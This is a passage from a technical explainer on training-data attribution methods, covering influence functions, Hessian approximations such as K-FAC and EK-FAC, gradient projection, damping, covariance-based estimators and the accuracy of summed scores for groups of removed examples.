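where g is the layer's gradient written as a vector. In the example with one weight, this gives the correct values of 1 and 8. The correction takes another pass through the data and a million extra numbers for the larger layer. It is exact when the gradient's components along the eigenvectors are uncorrelated. Otherwise the eigenvectors themselves are wrong, and rescaling them can't fix that.

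### What each step costs on small networks

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost at each of these steps. They used the Digits dataset, with 1,617 training images of 8 by 8 pixels and 179 query images, and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The networks had tanh activations, so H and G differ within layers. For each combination of depth, width and training length, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each, or 5,000 models per setting, and calculated the LDS from outputs averaged over the seeds.

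They also measured how closely each approximate inverse comes to inverting the true Hessian H. For an approximation M and a training gradient v, HM⁻¹v would equal v if M were exact, so they computed the error as the average of ‖HM⁻¹v − v‖²/‖v‖². They used no damping and ignored directions in which the curvature was below 0.0001 in absolute value.

Scores generally got worse as the matrix became less accurate, going from the Hessian to G, blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table splits the total change into these four steps. In each cell, the first number is the step's percentage share of the increase in matrix error, and the second is its percentage share of the drop in LDS.

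| Network and training | Hessian to G | G to blocks | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, width 16, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| Depth 8, width 16, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| Depth 8, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| Depth 4, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
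| Depth 1, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| Depth 1, width 32, 100 epochs | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| Depth 1, width 64, 100 epochs | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| Depth 1, width 128, 100 epochs | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

The abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of both the matrix error and the loss in attribution quality to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. The table supports this for the matrix error, where the eigenvalue step has the largest share in six of the eight settings. That step has the largest share of the drop in LDS in only two settings, and its share never reaches half. After ten epochs, replacing the Hessian with G accounts for 72% of the drop in LDS but only 4% of the matrix error.

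Part of this mismatch probably arises because the matrix error weights underestimates of curvature more heavily than overestimates. A direction with true curvature c and approximate curvature c′ contributes (c/c′ − 1)² to the error. An estimate at a tenth of the true value contributes 81, while one at ten times the true value contributes 0.81. A few underestimated eigenvalues can therefore dominate the matrix error, even if the queries barely depend on them.

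The shares also don't show how large the total loss is. The methods' LDS values were much closer together after 1,000 epochs than after ten, so a step responsible for 39% of the loss may lower LDS only slightly in a converged network. Depth had the opposite effect. Hong and colleagues found that deeper networks had much stronger links between layers and that K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well. They cite theory that links between blocks become negligible in networks with one hidden layer as the number of classes grows, but their measurements give little reason to extend this to deep networks.

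### No clear gain in a language model

*Under the Influence* reports that correcting the eigenvalues did not clearly improve attribution in its GPT-2-type language models, so its main experiments use plain K-FAC. This finding need not contradict the Digits results, because the two studies used the scores for different purposes.

The language-model study checked whether high-ranking training sentences contained the grammatical property or fact being tested. Suppose three sentences have true effects of 9, 5 and 1, and the first two contain the property. Estimates of 5, 9 and 1 still rank those two at the top, so the errors don't change the result of this test. They can lower the LDS, because it depends on how the effects add up over many random subsets.

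The language-model study also compressed the gradients before fitting K-FAC and normalised them when scoring. Compression mixes steep and flat directions, which can bring the eigenvalues closer together and leave less to correct. Normalisation removes any error that affects only a vector's length. Hong and colleagues did neither. Without damping, dividing by a curvature of 0.0002 multiplies a gradient by 5,000, so an error in a small eigenvalue has a very large effect.

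The correction therefore plausibly helps predict the results of retraining in small networks but adds little to retrieval in language models. Neither study shows whether it would help predict the results of retraining a language model. Finding out would require comparing K-FAC and EK-FAC against the same set of retrained language models.

### Compressing the gradients

TRAK and LoGra shorten the gradients before inverting anything. If g is a training gradient, g′ is a query gradient and P is a random matrix with only m rows, the damped score becomes

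(Pg′)ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Pg,

where F is the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the training examples. F uses the real labels, unlike K-FAC's average over labels drawn from the model. This makes a difference for a model that fits its training data closely. If a two-class model gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is 0.0001, while the Gauss-Newton curvature is 0.0099. A uniform factor of 99 would not change an undamped ranking, but it does change how strongly a given λ acts.

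P can itself be very large. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix and m = 4,096, it has about four billion entries. LoGra avoids this by giving P the same Kronecker structure as K-FAC, so that the gradient matrix V becomes P_E V P_Aᵀ. If P_E and P_A have 64 rows each, the result still has 4,096 entries, but the two projection matrices together have only 128,000.

LoGra's compressed gradient is also the gradient with respect to a small addition to the network. If we freeze the layer's weights W and add P_Eᵀ C P_A, where C is a 64 by 64 matrix that starts at zero, the gradient with respect to C is exactly P_E V P_Aᵀ. The low-rank adapters used in fine-tuning are similar, but training changes both of their thin outer matrices. An adapter of rank 8 on our layer has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. Adapter gradients are complete for fine-tuning that trained only the adapters, but if training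 changed every weight, they miss any effect that the adapters cannot reproduce.

Researchers often justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that a modest number of random dimensions approximately preserves the distances between a fixed set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances is not enough, because projection also changes the matrix to be inverted. For example, suppose the curvatures are again 10 and 0.1, and the projection P adds a gradient's two coordinates. The gradient (0, 1) keeps its length of 1, but its score with itself falls from 10 to 1/10.1, or about 0.1, because the projection merges the low-curvature direction with the high-curvature one.

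Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, projection preserves the scores of all gradients in the range of F only if it keeps those gradients distinct. This requires m to be at least the rank of F. In a large network the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so a million examples would need a projection with about a million rows.

Damping can reduce the requirement to the effective dimension,

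d(λ) = Σⱼ σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ),

where the σⱼ are the eigenvalues of F. An eigenvalue well above λ counts as almost one dimension and an eigenvalue well below it as almost none. For a matrix with eigenvalues 10 and 1 and a thousand eigenvalues of 0.001, the rank is 1,002. The effective dimension is about 12 for λ = 0.1 and about 502 for λ = 0.001.

Their theorem says that m proportional to d(λ)/ε², plus a term for the permitted chance of failure, keeps the error below

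ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(g′ᵀF⁻¹g′)

for all training and query gradients in the range of F, with F⁻¹ read as a pseudoinverse where necessary. For Gaussian projections, this dependence on d(λ) and ε cannot be improved in the worst case. However, the bound compares the error with undamped scores, so it can be very loose in flat directions. For a unit gradient along an eigenvalue of 0.001, the damped score with λ = 0.1 is 9.9, but the undamped one is 1,000. With ε = 0.05, the theorem allows an error of 50, five times the score itself.

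Factorised projections such as LoGra's also need more rows for high accuracy. Halving the error ε multiplies the required number of rows m by 16 instead of 4, although each row takes much less memory to store and much less compute to apply.

Query gradients can also have a component outside the range of F. The exact score ignores that component, but projection lets some of it leak into the score. Even with damping, the guarantee that limits this leakage again requires m to grow with the rank. The leakage was less serious in experiments on digit and photograph classifiers with 5,000 training examples, where the error, measured on gradients that included unseen queries, began to fall once m was roughly equal to d(λ). These experiments compared projected scores with unprojected ones and did not test how well either predicts retraining.

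TrackStar, another compressed method, replaces F with the average outer product of training and query gradients, computed in one block for each part of the network. According to *Under the Influence*, it also normalises the results. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they have in common. If every query uses the wording "X was born in", the gradient component for that wording is large in all of them, so dividing by the matrix shrinks that component and gives the names more weight. This may help retrieval, but the training loss contains no queries, so the matrix no longer approximates the curvature of that loss, and the score no longer estimates the effect of removing a training example.

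### Solving for the product step by step

Iterative solvers avoid storing the matrix. To find x = (G + λI)⁻¹v, they start from some x and repeatedly apply

x ← x − α(G + λI)x + αv,

where α is a step size. At the solution the two added terms cancel, so x stops changing. Each step needs only the product of G with a vector, which a mini-batch of training examples is enough to estimate. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, averages several such runs to reduce the noise.

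α must be small enough for the steepest direction, so the flat ones converge slowly. With λ = 0, curvatures of 10 and 0.1, α = 0.05 and a start from zero, the remaining error halves at every step in the steep direction but shrinks by only 0.5% in the flat one. After 100 steps, the steep component is essentially exact, while the flat component has reached 39% of its correct value. As in training, stopping after a limited number of steps acts like extra damping, here 1/(0.05 × 100) = 0.2. Someone who sets a small λ and stops early therefore gets more damping than they chose.

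ASTRA, the method in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, uses EK-FAC to speed up the iteration by dividing each step by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. Suppose the true curvatures in two directions are 10 and 0.1, and EK-FAC estimates them as 8 and 0.15. With α = 1 and a start from zero, one step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer, which is wrong by 25% in the first direction and 33% in the second. After five steps, both errors are below half a percent. EK-FAC's errors now affect only how fast the iteration converges, not its final accuracy.

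In the paper's comparisons, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. A step size of 0.01 worked for all four datasets where convergence was tracked, while the best step size for the ordinary iteration ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting, typically to around 0.5 for a single model. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where scores averaged over several trained models reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers, such as uncorrelated derivatives at different positions in the image, which may explain its low score there. ASTRA's extra iterations must be repeated for each query, but scanning the whole training set for influential examples usually takes more computation.

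To find where the improvement came from, the researchers also ran tests on MNIST and a dataset of clothing images in which they kept only the part of the solution in directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Including flatter directions raised the LDS considerably, and the LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result that projection can neglect directions with curvature well below λ, because their result concerns agreement with the damped score. If λ is so large that damping suppresses useful directions, a projection can reproduce the damped score accurately and still predict retraining badly.

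### Choosing the damping

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests how much settings like λ matter, using an MNIST network, a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR, and GPT-2. In one case, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions. The best settings also differed between datasets, so a default taken from another paper may work badly.

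TRAK's LDS sometimes fell when the projection kept more dimensions, although keeping more of the gradient should help. Wang and colleagues' results explain why. They found that scores with 8,192 dimensions were poor when λ was small but better than those with fewer dimensions once λ was tuned. More dimensions bring in more very small eigenvalues, which need more damping. Comparing projection sizes at a fixed λ can therefore mislead researchers about which is best.

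Tuning λ by LDS requires many retrained models, so Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose it without retraining. The LDS uses ranks and is therefore not differentiable, so they study how the ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size changes with λ instead. In their experiments, the LDS usually rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell. They use the analysis to derive an indicator of where to set λ that can be calculated from the existing model, and they report that it works for several kinds of influence function. The analysis assumes that queries resemble the training data, and the target is still the LDS, so the chosen λ may be less suitable for an unusual query or a different kind of removal.

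Hu and colleagues suggest tuning λ on a small validation set with a large projection, then setting m to a multiple of d(λ). This still requires some retraining. Multiples between 10 and 100 were sufficient in their experiments. For the matrix with an effective dimension of 12, that means about 120 to 1,200 rows, and the upper end exceeds the matrix's rank of 1,002. Projection saves work only if the eigenvalues fall quickly and the necessary multiple is small.

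### Replacing the inverse with covariances

We can also estimate influence by watching how losses vary together when the parameters move at random. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, samples parameters w near the trained ones, ŵ, with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²).

Parameters that fit the training data badly are unlikely, as are parameters far from ŵ. The influence of example z on a measurement m is then

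−Cov(L(z, w), m(w)).

This is the exact derivative, with respect to the weight on z, of the average of m over the sampled parameters. If m is a query's loss and tends to fall when the loss on z falls, more weight on z should reduce the query's loss.

No inverse has to be computed separately because the variance of the sampled fit already is the inverse of the curvature. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the four losses have a total curvature of 4, so with γ = 0 the sampled fit has a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1/4. If the fit is written as 4 + u, the loss on 10 is ½(6 − u)², or 18 − 6u + ½u², and its covariance with the fit is −6 × ¼ = −1.5. Removing the 10 lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the fit is −1.5, the same as the ordinary influence function gave. With γ = 4, the variance halves and the prediction becomes −0.75, as it did for damping of λ = 1. In general,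 γ corresponds to nλ.

The two methods give different results when the measurement is curved. For the loss on the value 2, the ordinary influence function predicts a change of −3, while the covariance method predicts −2.97 because it includes the squared terms of both losses. The correct change is −2, so the higher-order terms help only slightly here.

For a network, the method draws samples by running noisy gradient descent from the trained parameters ŵ. Each step follows a mini-batch gradient, pulls the parameters back towards ŵ and adds random noise. The method computes the loss on every training example and query of interest at each sampled point. Each score is the covariance between a training example's loss and a query's loss across these points. This works for any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC only handles linear and convolutional layers.

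On CIFAR-10, the covariance method's LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher when the attributed datasets were small and slightly lower when they were large. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the CIFAR-10 network, which has two million parameters. On a fine-tuned small language model, Pythia-14M, the covariance method did worse than EK-FAC. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

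Its main advantage is that it has no matrices to fit. When the researchers scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries with 2,000 samples, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models they timed, though they did not check those scores by retraining. The comparison would be less favorable for a large training set, because each sequence needs a forward pass at every sampled point. Scoring a million sequences with 2,000 samples takes two billion passes. The number of samples also limits how small an effect the method can detect. Even with 2,000 independent samples, two unrelated losses will typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. Successive steps of noisy gradient descent are not independent, so chance correlations are likely to be larger in practice.

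*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar covariance but gets its variation from a set of fine-tuned models. It trains each model on a random subset of the examples with random weights, then correlates the losses on training examples and queries across the models. In the simplest version of the derivation, the parameter covariance is proportional to H⁻¹FH⁻¹, which is approximately proportional to H⁻¹ only if F is close to H. On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE's LDS was comparable with EK-FAC's and higher than TRAK's or LoGra's. For language models, Pan and colleagues trained the variants with low-rank adapters to save compute and storage. Removing the examples that DAUNCE ranked highest from mathematical training data hurt the model more than removing those that LoGra chose.

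Both methods still depend on well-chosen settings. The Bayesian version needs a step size, a value for γ and a temperature that controls how widely the samples spread. Its LDS was stable over a wide range of these settings in the paper's tests, but good values for language models are still uncertain. A poor step size makes the samples inaccurate, which a better sampler could fix. But γ and the temperature, like λ, are part of the score's definition, so drawing more samples doesn't correct a bad choice of either.

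## From single examples to groups

A developer deciding whether to drop a data source needs to know the effect of removing all its examples together. The usual influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, and the LDS, which sums scores too, tests predictions of this kind. The sum follows from the formula. If we reweight several examples at once, their gradients add up and the same H⁻¹ multiplies all of them, so the group's score is

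I(z₁ and z₂) = I(z₁) + I(z₂).

For small enough changes in weight, the effects of individual examples add up because of a property of derivatives. For complete removal, adding them assumes that the effect of removing one example doesn't depend on which others are also removed. Under this assumption, we can find the 50 examples out of 1,000 whose joint removal should lower a measurement most by sorting the scores. Searching by retraining would mean trying more than 10⁸⁴ sets of 50.

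### Removing two numbers from four

In the earlier example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 was 4. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers it to 1.5, an exact change of −2.5.

| Method | Removing 3 | Removing 10 | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, added | +0.25 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Exact single removals, added | +0.33 | −2 | −1.67 |
| One Newton step for the pair | | | −2.5 |
| Retraining without the pair | | | −2.5 |

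The estimates differ only in the curvature they divide by. Influence functions divide by 1, the curvature with all four numbers present, so they ignore the curvature lost by removing either number. An exact single removal divides by 3/4, which accounts for the curvature lost with the number being removed but not with the other one. The Newton step divides by 1/2, the curvature that remains when both numbers are gone.

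If the two examples supply shares a and b of the total curvature, the correct multiplier for the summed influence estimate is 1/(1 − a − b), which is 2 here because each share is 1/4. The multipliers for removing one example at a time are 1/(1 − a) and 1/(1 − b), or 4/3 each. In a model with many parameters, the shares are matrices, and the correction can change the direction of the predicted shift as well as its length. The Newton step includes this correction, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group, and its prediction is no longer a sum over the group's members.

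### Redundancy and synergy

The error can be far larger than in this example. Suppose a model learns a weight w for a brand name that occurs in only two training reviews, which are nearly identical. Both reviews fit best at w = 1, and a small penalty pulls w towards zero. The part of the loss that involves w is

½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 1)² + 0.005w².

The fitted weight is 2/2.01, or about 0.995. Removing one review barely changes the weight because the other still supports it, but removing both leaves only the penalty, so the weight drops to zero.

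| Method | Removing one review | Removing both |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, added | −0.0025 | −0.005 |
| Exact single removals, added | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Newton step | −0.005 | −0.995 |
| Retraining | −0.005 | −0.995 |

Removing the pair lowers the curvature from 2.01 to 0.01, so the summed influence estimate is too small by a factor of 201. Even exact leave-one-out retraining would not measure how much the pair matters. A stronger penalty reduces the error. If the penalty's curvature were 1 instead of 0.01, the factor would be 3.

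This is redundancy, where either example alone has the same effect as both together. Synergy is the reverse, where examples are useful only in combination. For example, if one document names a novel's author and another gives the author's birthplace, a model may need both to answer where the novel's author was born. The table compares this case with one in which each document contains the whole answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

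| | Either document is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on A only | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on B only | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on neither | 0 | 0 |
| Single removals, added | 0 | −2 |
| Joint removal | −1 | −1 |

Summing the effects of removing each document alone gives zero in the redundant case and twice the effect of removing both in the synergistic case. If z_A and z_B are 1 when a document is present and 0 when it is absent, the outcome is z_A + z_B − z_A z_B under redundancy and z_A z_B under synergy. An additive score has no product term, and the best additive fit to the four outcomes gives each document a score of 0.5 in both cases, so the scores alone do not distinguish redundancy from synergy.

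### Good rankings with the wrong sizes

The first large test of summed scores was surprisingly favourable given these examples. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions, or their multi-class equivalent, on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they mostly chose groups with something in common, such as similar features, similar gradients or a strong influence on the same test example.

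The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were often badly wrong in size. They were usually too small, though not consistently so for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Results were similar for groups that arose naturally. When the researchers grouped a language dataset by the crowdworker who wrote each example, the rank correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

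Koh and colleagues also showed that good rankings are not guaranteed. On artificial data, they found groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. Even when each group was made of copies of a single example, the estimates could rank the groups badly because the correction factor varied widely. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction, as with the two reviews. Their theory allowed much worse rankings than they observed on real data, and they left open why this was so and whether the pattern would hold for neural networks.

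### Rescaling each score

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer an explanation for the good rankings, along with a cheap improvement. Their method takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds the results:

Σ (H without zᵢ)⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), summed over the removed examples.

Here H is the Hessian of the summed loss, so no factor of 1/n is needed. In logistic regression, each term is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example supplies. For the four numbers, every leverage is 1/4, so the method gives −1.67, the same as the sum of the exact single-removal effects. The method remains additive and needs no new matrix inversion for each group.

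If most examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by about the same factor. Ordinary influence functions then rank groups correctly but underestimate their effects, as Koh and colleagues found. The ranking can be wrong when leverage varies across examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regressions on images, emails and sounds, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training data. In most cases the rescaled predictions were close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were too small. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, ordinary influence functions also put the groups in the wrong order, because how much they underestimated an effect depended on how the group was chosen. Rescaling corrected the order. On the sound data, the rescaled predictions were visibly imperfect.

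Their theorem has stricter conditions than these experiments might suggest. Each example's loss must be convex, no example may supply nearly all the curvature in any direction, and different examples must overlap little in their gradients and curvature. A group can contain at most 1/(2δC) examples, where δ measures the overlap in curvature and C grows as a single example's share of the curvature approaches one. For the two reviews, δ is about 0.5 and C about 2, so the limit is about half an example and the theorem doesn't cover the pair. Rescaling multiplies the estimate for the pair by 2, but the correct factor is 201.

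The theorem also bounds only the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step, not the gap to retraining. The bound grows with k², where k is the number of examples removed. For linear regression with random Gaussian features and sufficiently more training examples (n) than parameters (d), an informal calculation in the paper implies that the relative gap is small when k is much less than n/√d. The cat and dog task has 9,600 images and 2,048 parameters, so n/√d is about 212, or 2% of the data. This figure is only a rough guide because it omits constants and logarithmic factors.

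### How the errors grow

Earlier guarantees for Newton steps and influence functions usually required the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive value for all parameters. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this. An example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability, and this falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Adding a penalty of strength λ restores strong convexity, but the error bound then grows as 1/λ³, which is large for the small penalties used in practice.

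In their later comparison of the two methods, Rubinstein and Hopkins replace this condition with a local one. The loss on the remaining data must be strongly convex near the point the Newton step reaches, and its curvature must not change much along the way. If these conditions hold, there is a minimum close to that point. If the loss is also convex everywhere, this minimum is the retrained model.

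They worked out how the errors scale for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Each entry in the table should be divided by n² and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Distance between parameters | Random group, on average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd | k² + kd |
| Influence functions and Newton step | k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2} | k² + k^{1/2}d^{3/2} |

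When d is much larger than k, the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about √(d/k) for both random groups and the worst group. When k is much larger than d, it is still more accurate by a factor of about √(k/d) for random groups, but the table implies no such advantage for the worst group.

We can compare these errors with the size of the effect. Each gradient has length about √d and random gradients partly cancel, so removing k random examples moves the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n. The relative error is about (k + d)/n for influence functions and √(kd)/n for the Newton step. Influence functions therefore have a large relative error for models with many parameters, even when only one example is removed.

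However, the proof requires both k and d to be much smaller than √n. For a million examples, that means well under 1,000 removals and 1,000 parameters. By the same calculation, the relative errors are then below about 0.2%, ignoring constants. The large errors that Koh and colleagues observed occur outside this range. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the formulas for random groups, with small changes, to hold more widely, but they have not proved it.

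They also found that, within this range, the rescaled method is nearly as accurate as the Newton step for the worst groups but not for large random ones. Removing half the data at random roughly halves the total curvature, and a sum of single-removal estimates does not capture this change. To correct for it, they multiply the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k). With the four numbers, this gives −3.33 instead of −2.5 because it counts part of the lost curvature twice. With 1,000 numbers and 500 removed, it overshoots by only 0.1%, while the estimate without the extra factor is about half the correct size. The corrected method was also substantially more accurate for random removals in a logistic regression on film reviews.

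### Opposing effects within a group

A group's total score also doesn't show how much the scores vary within the group. Two examples with scores of 5 and −5 have the same total as two with scores of 0. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures this spread as half the variance of the members' scores. In three models, including two neural networks, random groups with a larger spread tended to have a larger squared error in the summed estimate. However, the spread does not limit the error. Because the two reviews are identical, they have no spread and would look safe by this measure, although their summed estimate is wrong by a factor of 201.

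The same paper corrects the sum by accounting for the curvature it leaves out. The method divides the removed examples into two clusters, each with similar gradients, adds up the predicted parameter shifts within each cluster, and scales each total by a multiplier. It chooses the multipliers that minimise an approximate loss after subtracting the removed examples' curvature. For the four numbers, a single multiplier of 2 is enough to turn −1.25 into −2.5. In a larger model, one multiplier can only lengthen or shorten the predicted shift, while two can also change its direction.

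For each of three models, Choi and colleagues removed 100 random groups and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples. The plain sum ranked the groups well, but a single multiplier improved R² in all three. A second multiplier raised the median R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1% removed, and from 0.993 to 0.995 for a digit classifier with 10% removed.

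These are very good results for neural networks, but the comparison was with the PBRF, which stays close to the current model, rather than with retraining. They provide little evidence about a network trained from scratch without the group.

### Fitting the interactions directly

We can retrain on many subsets of the training data instead of correcting derivatives, then fit a function, called a datamodel, that predicts the outcome for a new subset. A linear datamodel gives each unit of data a fixed contribution, so, like any other sum, it has difficulty with redundancy and synergy. Adding a term for every combination of units would solve this, but would require about 16.8 million terms for just 24 units.

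Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use products to keep the number of parameters manageable. One version predicts the outcome as

v(z) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ zⱼ),

where zⱼ is 1 if unit j is in the training data and 0 otherwise. With R products and d units, there are 2dR parameters to fit. Synergy among ten units needs only one product, z₁z₂…z₁₀, whereas a model limited to pairs cannot represent it. Redundancy is also compact, since the probability of having at least one of several interchangeable sources can be written as 1 − Π(1 − zⱼ). A second version links the units in a chain, which works best when related units are next to each other.

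The main experiment used questions that required applying three learned relations in sequence. Some of the 24 groups of training data taught the same relation and so were redundant, while groups teaching different relations complemented one another. The researchers trained a separate transformer from scratch on each subset. The table gives the normalised squared error on unseen subsets and the error in predicting the effect of removing every group that teaches one needed relation.

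| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel method | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear model, so its main problem was the additive form rather than a shortage of data. The model with triples predicted ordinary subsets much better than the linear one but was worse at predicting the effect of joint removal. Predicting well on average over random subsets doesn't guarantee a good prediction for the particular group someone wants to remove.

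Interactions mattered less in tasks that resembled ordinary fine-tuning. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel had an R² of 0.579 and a single sum-of-products model had 0.668. Both values varied considerably between data splits (standard deviations 0.048 and 0.084). Adding pairwise terms to the linear model did not help. On news classification, the chain version estimated average contributions slightly better than the linear model at 128 subsets, but other methods did better across the full range of subset counts.

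This requires retraining, which influence functions were meant to avoid. A thousand runs may be feasible for a small transformer and 24 groups, but not for pretraining a large language model or for millions of separate examples.

### Groups in deep networks

None of the convex error bounds carries over to a deep network. The local theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins allows a non-convex loss, but in that case it guarantees only that some local minimum lies near the Newton step, and training from scratch may end at a different one.

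In a network, a group's effect is often easier to detect than a single example's. In the earlier calculation, detecting an effect 50 times smaller than the seed noise took 20,000 runs on each side. If 100 such examples push the output the same way and their effects add up, the group's effect is twice the seed noise, and the same formula gives two runs on each side. If their directions are random, the effect grows only about tenfold, and 200 runs on each side are needed. But the straight-line approximation gets worse as groups get larger, so a group large enough to detect with few runs may be too large for its summed score to be accurate.

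The retrained transformers provide the clearest evidence that this can matter. The linear datamodel fitted only 25 numbers to hundreds of results, so it was probably close to the best possible additive predictor for those subsets. Adding up even perfect influence scores could hardly have worked much better. But the task was built to contain strong interactions, and the Qwen2-7B results suggest that a sum can capture a good part of the effect when interactions are weaker.

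For random, varied groups in a network, summed scores are thus a reasonable first guess at how the groups rank, but they predict the size of each group's effect less reliably. They do much worse on near-duplicates. Adding the copies' scores and treating them as one unit doesn't help, because the same H⁻¹ still multiplies every gradient. Recomputing the curvature without the whole unit gives a better estimate, and for the two reviews it gives the correct −0.995. The correction by Choi and colleagues makes a similar adjustment for networks, but they tested it on random groups. When 1% of the data is removed at random, both members of a given pair are removed only about once in 10,000 groups, so those tests provide almost no evidence about duplicates.

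## What happens when the model or the data changes

Most of the retraining tests so far have used small networks and queries from the same source as the training data. Tracing the behaviour of a commercial language model involves a larger network, a larger corpus, prompts unlike anything in that corpus, and a later stage of training on different data. These changes usually occur together, but they affect different parts of the method and can change the error in opposite directions.

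### More parameters and more data

Widening a network can make the first-order approximation more accurate. When many weights contribute to each output, each weight has to move less to change that output, so the network stays closer to a linear function of its weights during training. Bae and colleagues measured less linearisation error in wider networks.

However, larger models also require coarser approximations of the curvature, and extra depth tends to strengthen the links between layers, which most of these approximations ignore. We therefore can't determine from theory whether the total error rises or falls with model size. When Basu and colleagues widened their iris network, agreement with retraining fell despite any gain in linearity.

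More training data reduces the weight of each example, which helps the first-order approximation, as it did for the mean. But it also makes the estimate harder, and sometimes impossible, to check. If an example's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the variation between seeds stays the same, the number of retraining runs needed to detect the effect grows in proportion to n². Ten times as much data then requires a hundred times as many runs, and each run takes longer.

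Developers usually train larger models on more data, so comparing a small model with a large one rarely shows whether the size or the data caused the difference.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work on influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

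"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of retraining. For small regression and image networks, it measured how well the influence scores of 500 random training examples correlated with the PBRF. It repeated the check on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries, using a large number of training steps to approximate the PBRF. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, and both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients. The paper did not run this check on its three larger models, and it did not address how well the PBRF captures the training effects it set out to study.

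They also left out the attention layers and searched only part of the training corpus, usually at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. With scores this uneven, a partial search probably misses some of the most influential texts.

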